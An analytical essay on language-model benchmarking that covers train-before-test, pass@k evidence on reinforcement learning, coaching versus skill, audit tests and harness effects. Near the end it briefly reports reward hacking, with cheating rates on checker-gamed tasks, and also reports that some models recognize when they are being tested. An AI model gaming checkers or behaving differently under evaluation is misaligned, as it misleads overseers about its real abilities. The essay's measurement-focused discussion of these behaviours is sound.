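Scores after fine-tuning depend on the data used. Zhang and colleagues avoid choosing the data by using each benchmark's own training set, but this only works where a suitable one exists. With Wang and Heckel's method, scores on MATH-500 varied by less than one point when they changed the single labelled example, compared with more than 16 points for fine-tuning on different data sets. Their method uses majority voting, which requires answers that software can compare. It doesn't suit programming, because two correct programs may have no line in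 common.

Fine-tuning every model before the test is slow. For a model with 0.6 billion weights on GSM8K, Wang and Heckel needed 19 minutes for direct evaluation and just over two hours for their method. Fine-tuning on the two large collections of mathematics problems from the original MMLU and GSM8K experiment took ten hours, plus the time for testing. Zhang and colleagues reply that a tester can use fewer benchmarks if rankings carry over from one to the next. That is a fair reply for models of very different sizes, but rankings of similarly sized models carry over poorly, so the tester would still need many benchmarks to compare them.

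Both methods change a model's weights, which companies that sell access to their models often forbid or restrict. Outside testers therefore mostly can't use either method on the strongest public models, which are the ones people most want to compare. Zhang and colleagues blame the companies, and hope that this kind of testing will give companies a reason to allow fine-tuning. Until then, testers can put solved examples in the prompt, which brings some of the benefit but doesn't fully equalize the models' preparation.

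Someone who opens a chatbot gets the model as the company released it, with whatever preparation it has had. If one model answers medical questions well today and another would do so after training, the first is the better choice for that person. Zhang therefore recommends direct evaluation for people who will use a model unchanged. Train-before-test is for people who will adapt a model to their own data, and for developers deciding which version of an unfinished model to develop further. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues recommended making train-before-test a default part of benchmarking. In the final version of their paper, they call it a complement to direct evaluation.

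### Does equal training teach what it should control for?

The hardest objection to answer is that equal training may teach weaker models what stronger ones already knew. If it does, the final scores can't show which models knew it beforehand. The objection also applies to the original experiment on MMLU and GSM8K.

This matters little to someone choosing a model to adapt, who wants to know how much the model learns from training, but it matters a great deal to someone asking whether a developer's training added real ability. Wilson's result makes the second question harder to answer. If majority voting moves a model in nearly the same direction as the true answers do, then Wang and Heckel gave the base models much the same treatment as developers had given the reasoning models. The base models would catch up whether that treatment brings out old abilities or quickly teaches new ones.

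Researchers have begun to look for ways to distinguish teaching a model something new from eliciting what it already has. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions of both. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a more direct test, which limits how many weights can change. Gemma-3-27B has a known hidden tendency to express distress. Training 5% of the adjustable weights was enough to bring it out almost fully. Teaching the model to answer English questions in Greek, or to mention birds in nearly every sentence, took at least 25%.

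The same test could in principle show whether a benchmark skill was already present, but the number of weights may measure how near the model was to showing a behaviour more than whether it had the underlying ability. Gemma could surely write Greek before this training but was not in the habit of doing so in reply to English.

### Does reinforcement learning extend reasoning?

Whether the reasoning models' lost lead was only task familiarity depends on what reinforcement learning adds to a model. Researchers often study this by giving models many attempts at each problem. The measure pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, then

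pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will almost always fail on a single try, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. Training that raises the chance per attempt from 1% to 20% increases pass@1 twentyfold, but it raises pass@256 only from 92% to nearly 100%. If the trained model also solves problems that the base model never solves, the gap between them should persist even with many attempts.

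In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that base models often catch up with their trained versions when both get enough attempts. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, observed the same pattern with Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning nearly doubled the share of problems solved on a single attempt, from 10.0% to 19.3%. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% and the trained one 61.4%.

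They then looked for the source of the gain by having the two models write answers together. Both models proposed each next token, and where the proposals differed, they used the trained model's choice. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet the combination achieved 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, achieved 35%. That word contains no mathematics, so this part of the gain must come from eliciting ability the base model already had.

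The other results are harder to interpret. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate how the trained model checks itself, cut the base model's score to 4.5%. Choosing the right word at the right place helped, but that may itself be a skill. A small share of tokens can also have a large effect, because each one affects everything the base model writes next. The combined answers were almost twice as long as the base model's own. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, significantly more than the trained model alone. Zhang, Lu and colleagues say this doesn't establish that reinforcement learning creates new ways of reasoning.

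Training can even reduce the number of problems a model can solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) traces such losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. Training uses a limited number of attempts, which may not include any of the rare successes, so the model can lose the ability to solve those problems.

Lucky guesses can inflate a model's score when it gets many attempts at each problem. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random 256 times would have about a 23% chance of hitting the right answer at least once. Some of the base model's late successes may therefore be lucky guesses, which would make it look closer to the trained model than it is.

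There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do. Wu and colleagues generated long arithmetic problems with random numbers, which no model could have memorized. Training with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B above their estimate of the base model's best performance, while random rewards brought no reliable improvement and reversed rewards made the model worse. Yuan and colleagues taught models two operations separately and withheld all examples that combined them. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the operations, and the new ability carried over to other settings.

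Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that both sides can be right because the outcome depends on the starting model. Suppose a model can reverse a word and can replace each letter with the next one in the alphabet. If it sometimes does both in sequence, reinforcement learning can make it reliable. If it can do each step but almost never both together, it first needs to succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to have something to reward. If it can't do one of the steps at all, it needs to learn that step from examples.

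Qu tested part of this on three small models with artificial tasks. Models that had mastered every step still failed to improve when no complete solution appeared during training. A modest number of worked examples of the combined task was enough for reinforcement learning to then produce large gains. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports a similar condition in a different setting, where a model learned a new action only after that action had succeeded in enough groups of attempts, and the number needed could be predicted before training.

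The condition follows from how the training works, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about the hardest problems and argues that a suitable sequence of tasks can enable a model to exceed its starting limits.

Outside mathematics, *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) studied models that work through a computer's command line. Reinforcement learning left the models' basic skills largely as they were but changed how the models combined them over a whole task. For a relatively weak model, it worked worst without earlier training on examples. The researchers think varied examples supply skills that reinforcement learning can build on. This could also explain why models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning kept their lead in Wang and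 Heckel's tests, since they had learned from solutions they might never have produced themselves.

Most of the reasoning models that lost their lead had started from a base model that could already solve many of the test problems. In such cases, reinforcement learning mainly makes success more frequent, and a short round of similar practice can do the same for the base model. The result is good evidence that those models had gained little reasoning ability that their base models lacked, but weak evidence about longer training on harder tasks or about models much larger than the 7-billion-weight models Wang and Heckel worked with. More frequent success is still valuable. A person who asks a question once is better served by a model that is right 19% of the time than by one that is right 10% of the time, even if both would find the answer at least once in 256 attempts.

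## Whether training on the test task is coaching or skill

A lead that disappears after a short round of practice may still have been useful to everyone who used the model before then. So the experiments with equal preparation don't settle whether newer models owe their lead to coaching or to skill. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't use the word "coaching", but their results suggest an argument for it:

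1. Newer models score higher than older ones that had the same amount of pretraining compute.
2. A short period of identical training on the test task removes the lead.
3. If short training can remove a difference in scores, the models didn't differ in the ability that the test is meant to measure.
4. The lead therefore came from coaching.

The evidence for the first two statements is good on MMLU and GSM8K but patchier on harder benchmarks. The third statement is a general principle rather than a finding, and it is too strong as stated.

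### Is a quickly learned skill still a skill?

Suppose one bookkeeper already knows a firm's accounting software and another learns it in an afternoon. By evening they work equally well, but a test that morning would have correctly shown that only the first could do the job. Learning a skill quickly shows that it is easy to acquire, but doesn't show that the learner already had it.

The practice was also short compared with pretraining, but far longer than a crash course would be for a human pupil. The material for GSM8K contained about 600,000 worked problems. A pupil who solved one every two minutes for eight hours a day would need almost seven years to get through it once.

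Answering in a usable form matters too. If a company's software expects replies in a certain layout, a reply that ignores the layout is useless even if the content is correct. For these users, a newer model that follows instructions is better than an older one that doesn't.

A defender of the argument can reply that it matters what the practice could have taught. Suppose the bookkeepers take a test of tax law on the unfamiliar software, and an afternoon of software lessons closes the gap between their scores. The lessons contained no tax law, so the original gap can't have come from differences in knowledge of tax law. This suggests a narrower principle that if training removes a difference in scores but couldn't have taught the tested ability, the difference lay in something else.

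MMLU fits the narrower principle fairly well, because the practice was mostly reading comprehension and could hardly have taught the knowledge that MMLU tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models do better on MMLU largely because they are better at answering multiple-choice questions, not necessarily because they "know more".

GSM8K doesn't fit, because the practice and the test were both school mathematics. The older models may have caught up by learning mathematics, which is the ability in question. The newer models' lead on GSM8K could still have come from coaching, but this experiment can't show that it did.

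Even on MMLU, training on the test task is less blameworthy than the word "coaching" suggests. Koretz accepts that a little practice with an unfamiliar format can make scores more accurate. Many of the older models did no better than guessing until they had practised, so their first scores were too low. For someone who reads MMLU as a measure of knowledge, the newer models' scores may have been accurate, and the mistake was to compare them with the older models' first scores.

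### Audit tests for models

An audit test is a more direct way to judge a gain. If training raises a benchmark score by 20 points, a 15-point rise on a comparable audit test suggests that most of the gain carried over, while a 2-point rise suggests that most of it didn't. Scores from before training are needed on both tests, because without them a low score on a harder audit test could be mistaken for evidence of inflation.

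Testers don't need the earlier scores if the two tests are equally difficult. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI commissioned GSM1k, a set of school math problems meant to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, a sign that they had fitted the old ones too closely, while the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both.

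A test like GSM1k can show whether a model memorized questions, but not whether it practiced the task. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of school problems should do well on any new set of the same kind. An audit test can show whether the skill extends further only if it differs meaningfully from the benchmark.

One option is to change the questions' wording. Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically shifted scores. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) applies the idea to six benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU, asking every model the same questions in a median of seven to ten wordings each to separate breadth from reliability. A model can score 50% by answering half the questions correctly in every wording, which shows gaps in what it can do, or by answering every question correctly in half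 its wordings, which shows that its success depends on how people ask. Success mainly with a benchmark's original wording would point to memorization or coaching.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combined new questions with close variants. Its 544 questions come in families of four, and most people find them easy. One asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when success required consistently correct answers across repeated attempts and the variants in a family.

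Occasional slips would produce most of that drop, so it doesn't show that models had learned one version of a question but not its neighbours. If a model gets each answer right 97% of the time, and its errors are unrelated, it gets four in a row right 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time. Each family of questions also started from one that at least one of five models had failed, so the questions aren't a random sample of easy ones. Pictures account for 73% of the wrong answers.

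*Humanity's First Exam* has no partner benchmark, so it can't be used to measure how far another score is inflated. It is more informative about deployment, since a business that automates a task needs the right answer every time.

An audit test soon becomes another task that developers can train for. According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, leading models improved significantly on the exam over six months, and the company is asking the public for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Kelly and colleagues published only about a fifth of the exam's questions, which protects the rest from leaking. But developers now know the exam's 20 categories and can write practice material for them.

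Some benchmarks include an audit test. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions with 2,500 public questions and a private set for detecting overfitting. Developers can also write a new version of an old test. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of hacking skill, but when OpenAI released the model, it was concerned that the model might have already seen the software flaws used in the test. The company built another version using flaws from the previous three months.

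ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Models play through a harness, the software that presents the game and passes on the moves. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game it knew, using a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The strategy in the harness did not carry over to the unfamiliar game. This is a very pure form of coaching, although people had put it into the harness rather than the model's weights.

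### Does practice in one environment help in another?

Developers increasingly train models in simulated workplaces or computer systems where a program sets tasks and checks the results. The evidence that this training helps on other tasks is limited but not negative. Kang and colleagues trained a customer service agent that earned more partial credit on a different tool-use benchmark but fully completed only one more task. In Lyu's comparison, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised scores on general multiple-choice tests only slightly once the scoring ignored where the answer appeared.

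*GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed to measure this kind of transfer. It has 24 groups of ten office tasks, in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. Each group is set in one imaginary organization with rules that a model can't know in advance, such as when an invoice expires. Each of the five practice tasks reveals some of the rules. The five test tasks combine the rules in ways that no practice task did, so an agent that remembers only what it did in practice will fail.

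The agents' weights stayed the same. Each agent wrote down what it had learned as reusable instructions and had them available during the test. Practice improved every agent's accuracy, by up to 16.44 points. But this gain comes partly from how the researchers built the benchmark, since they kept only groups in which practice with model answers had raised a trial agent's score by about 10 to 30 points.

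Zhou and colleagues didn't select for transfer between groups, so their results on transfer are more informative. Agents that studied model answers improved most reliably within their own group, but their instructions could lower scores in other groups. Instructions that agents wrote after seeing only the scores of their own attempts carried over better. Zhou and colleagues compare learning from model answers to supervised fine-tuning, and learning from scores to reinforcement learning. If the comparison holds for training that changes weights, reinforcement learning should be less prone to narrow gains, but their experiment doesn't test that.

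Poor transfer is also not always a fault. One company's rule about expired invoices is wrong at another, and a good employee who changed jobs would stop using it. The habit of looking for such rules should carry over.

Practice environments can also teach a model to satisfy the checker without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The security company Gray Swan tested for this in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and two Claude models 4.1%, while models from several other companies cheated more than 10% of the time. If a practice environment and a benchmark use checkers with the same flaw, training can raise the score by teaching the model to exploit that flaw. A second benchmark with a different checker would reveal this.

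### What the score is for

If one model has practised on 100,000 multiple-choice questions and another on none, a difference in their scores as released could come from the training method or from the practice. To compare the methods, researchers need to give both models the same preparation. The comparison is less straightforward when the practice is the method, as when a team proposes mixing instruction data into pretraining. Equal preparation then shows whether the mixture achieves more than a little fine-tuning at the end would, and on MMLU it apparently doesn't.

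A company that plans to adapt a model cares about how well it performs afterward. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that people rarely use base models unchanged, so comparing them as released is a poor guide. One model's lead over another is worth no more to this company than the cost of closing it. If some practice questions and a few hours of computing would close the gap, the company can ignore it and choose on other grounds, such as price.

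A buyer who will use the model unchanged should test it as released, as Zhang advises, and with questions in the format the buyer's staff will use. Koretz objects to teaching pupils to eliminate wrong options partly because tasks outside school are seldom multiple-choice, and most of what people ask a chatbot is not multiple-choice either.

Preparation does the most damage when a score is put to its broadest use, judging how capable a model is in general. Kearns observes that people care whether a system can do mathematics well enough to file taxes or price insurance, not how it does on any particular mathematics benchmark. He suggests that many imperfect benchmarks together can give a good estimate, because their separate errors should average out.

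Averaging only removes errors that differ from one benchmark to the next. If familiarity with lettered options adds seven points to a model's score on each of ten tests, it also adds seven points to the average. Tests in varied formats would help more than a larger number of similar ones. Kearns's statistical model, which separates a language model's size from its abilities, predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than an earlier method that derives abilities from benchmark scores without this separation. But no such analysis can remove an advantage present in all its data.

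### Two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra

One model can have two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 that are both correct. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, describes two harnesses. The standard harness works the same way for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes that it selects. The provider adapter uses the developer's own features for long tasks, which preserve the model's internal reasoning between moves and condense the record when it grows too long.

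The table combines those results with later ones that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The dollar amounts are the cost of running the test.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% ($26,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9% ($5,500) | 98.2% ($1,500) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% ($24,200) | 100% ($4,100) |

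GPT-6.2 Astra has the same weights in both columns, so the 29.7-point difference comes from the set-up rather than from training on the test task, but it raises the same problem of interpretation. Astra leads Sol by 15.4 points with the standard harness and by 1.8 with the adapter. GPT-6.2 Astra's improvement over GPT-6 Astra is 7.6 points in one column and 0.1 in the other, where the only visible progress is in the cost.

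For a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's own tools, the 100% score is more relevant. The 70.3% is better for comparing models from different companies. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports researchers' objection that rival developers can't use the adapter. That objection is sound for a ranking of companies but doesn't matter to the customer. Even the standard harness may put some models at a disadvantage, because a model trained with its earlier reasoning available could perform worse without it.

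The adapter differs from the hand-built harness that failed on a new game. It manages memory, which any long task requires, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with it on games that aren't public, so the gain carried over to unfamiliar games. That result doesn't show whether the gain extends beyond games. The organizers say a top score doesn't prove general intelligence, since the benchmark's closed and predictable puzzles leave out much of the real world's complexity.

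### Altitude training and its limits

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues defend training on the test task by comparing it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics. The Games took place in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, and runners who had trained at altitude in their home countries were better prepared. The results were hotly debated, but the organizers didn't ban altitude training, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to train. The researchers conclude that competitors will always use what they know about test conditions, and that testers should give every model the same preparation because they can't reliably detect or prevent this.

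The story supports permitting the practice better than it supports equalizing it. A runner from a flat country had to travel to train at altitude, and the organizers didn't pay for the trip. The proposal for language models goes further, because the tester supplies the preparation. The comparison also leaves out that test scores are hard to interpret because they are meant to stand for a larger domain. A race in Mexico City only has to decide who is fastest there that day. If people used it to predict times at sea level, they would have to ask how much of a runner's advantage came from thin air.

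Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues admit that equal preparation may not remove a developer's advantage if the developer has trained on proprietary data that no tester can match.

A new robotics benchmark lets models practice without changing their weights, so it can include models whose developers don't allow outsiders to fine-tune them. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes how the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine models control a simulated robot. Each model got five practice runs per task, during which it could develop a strategy and save instructions, and was then tested on unfamiliar scenes. The models performed very differently despite equal practice. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 and the lowest model scored 29.1. Five runs can't cancel out a large difference in earlier training, so a developer that had already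 used robot simulators would probably keep some of its advantage.

For some tests, giving every model the same practice would destroy what the tester wants to measure. ARC-AGI-3 tests how models cope with the unfamiliar, and its games would become familiar if every model could practise them, so the case for restricting practice is strong. Under the policy in ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified*, the test taker must not know what the test will be. The foundation publishes some tasks, keeps others private and requires companies not to retain the ones it sends to their models. It also does not let developers use its evaluations to refine a model step by step. It can withdraw results and bar anyone who targets the private tasks.

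The foundation also checks the gap between public and private scores. For outside submissions on ARC-AGI-2, it accepts a new score only if the gap is at most three percentage points. For ARC-AGI-3 it allows 15 points, partly because the public games are harder, and this wider margin could hide some inflation. Keeping the test games private also can't prevent developers from writing their own games in the same style. Newer models outscored older ones even on GPQA, whose questions are restricted, but the lead disappeared once all the models had practised on other multiple-choice questions.

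Disclosure is less demanding for developers than restriction. A developer could list the benchmark training sets it used, the practice environments it modelled on particular tests, and the tests it wrote after training had ended. OpenAI did some of this in September 2026, when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which of its alignment evaluations it had constructed after training and how one of them related to the training. Such a statement doesn't correct a score, but readers can use it to work out which audit test to ask for. Disclosure also depends on developers knowing what is in their data, and the makers of Soofi S had trained on GPQA without realizing it.

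### Four hard cases

The table shows whether a higher benchmark score supports each of four conclusions after a particular kind of preparation.

| Preparation | The training method is better | The model is better to adapt | The model is better to deploy | The model is more capable in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's public training set | If all models had it | If all models had it | For similar tasks | Only if other tests agree |
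| Synthetic variants of the test questions | No | No | Only with new questions | No |
| Practice environments modelled on the benchmark | If all models had them | If all models had them | For similar work, with a sound checker | Only if unlike tasks improve |
| Drill in the answer format | If all models had it | If all models had it | If users need the format | Only until the format is no longer an obstacle |

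Benchmark makers publish training sets so that people will train on them, and for decades shared training sets made comparisons fair. Training on them becomes a problem when some developers do it and others, like Meta with Llama 3, don't. Disclosing the practice in the model's documentation would remove much of the confusion, but it wouldn't justify a claim about general ability, because a training set usually shares its authors, style and omissions with the test.

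Training on variants of the test questions counts as cheating, since nobody could have made them without opening the test. The variants may still teach the model something. Olmo 3 improved as much on murder mysteries that had no near-copies in its training data as on those that did. But a developer who trains on such variants can no longer use the test to show this and has to find new questions. Variants of questions from the public training set, by contrast, should be judged the same way as the training set itself.

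Practice environments are the kind of test preparation that most plausibly teaches a skill. A trainee at an airline's service desk would also rehearse with invented customers, and few people would call that coaching. But if the practice and the test share more than the job itself, such as the same airline, rules and checking program, a model can learn those particulars instead of the job. A developer could guard against this, as *GDPevo* does, by holding back some combinations of rules for the final test. That would support a claim about customer service, but a claim about agents in general would also require gains on quite different tasks, which the evidence so far suggests will be smaller.

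Practice in an answer format is the easiest preparation to add later, so it is a poor reason to prefer a training method or a model to build on. When choosing a model to deploy, whether that practice should count depends on the format. Few users need a model that answers multiple-choice questions with a letter, but software that connects a model to a calendar or a database accepts only correctly formatted commands, so mastering that format makes a model more useful.

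The last cell of the table is the least obvious. Someone interested in general ability should welcome practice with the multiple-choice format as long as the format prevents a model from showing what it knows. Once it no longer does, gains from practice are suspect. A tester can look for that point by asking the same questions without options at several stages of the practice. If the multiple-choice score keeps rising while the score without options stays flat, the model is probably learning to exploit the options.

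### Where the comparison with schools fails

A developer chooses everything a model has ever read, whereas a teacher has perhaps a year to influence pupils who already know a great deal. This greater control weakens the reasoning behind ordinary tests. In Koretz's example, a test of 40 words can stand for a whole vocabulary because people who know those words usually know many others. A developer can break this link, on purpose or by accident. Mizrahi and colleagues produced a model that did well on HellaSwag but barely beat guessing on MMLU, a result that would be very strange in a person. Judging a model's general ability therefore takes more evidence, from more varied tests, than judging a pupil's.

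People use language models to answer exam-like questions, repair software and sort documents, which are much the same tasks that benchmarks contain. Training on a test task is therefore sometimes training for the job itself. School leavers are not hired to sit examinations, so preparation that would be narrow coaching for a pupil can be ordinary vocational training for a model.

Audit tests are also easier to run on models than on pupils. A tester can keep a copy of the model from before the training and give both versions thousands of questions, which no school could do with a child. Phelps distrusts audit tests with low stakes because pupils may not try. Models don't get bored, though some recognize when they are being tested, and OpenAI's system card warns readers to take this into account. These differences make it easier to compare training methods, or models to adapt, but they don't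 change what counts as a good comparison.

The amount of practice matters more. In a school, drilling one topic takes time from another, so heavy preparation usually leaves gaps. A model can work through hundreds of thousands of problems in a few hours, and a developer with enough good material could cover every kind of problem in a limited domain such as school arithmetic. The score would then be accurate, even if the developer had deliberately aimed at it. General ability is harder to cover because nobody has a complete list of what it includes.
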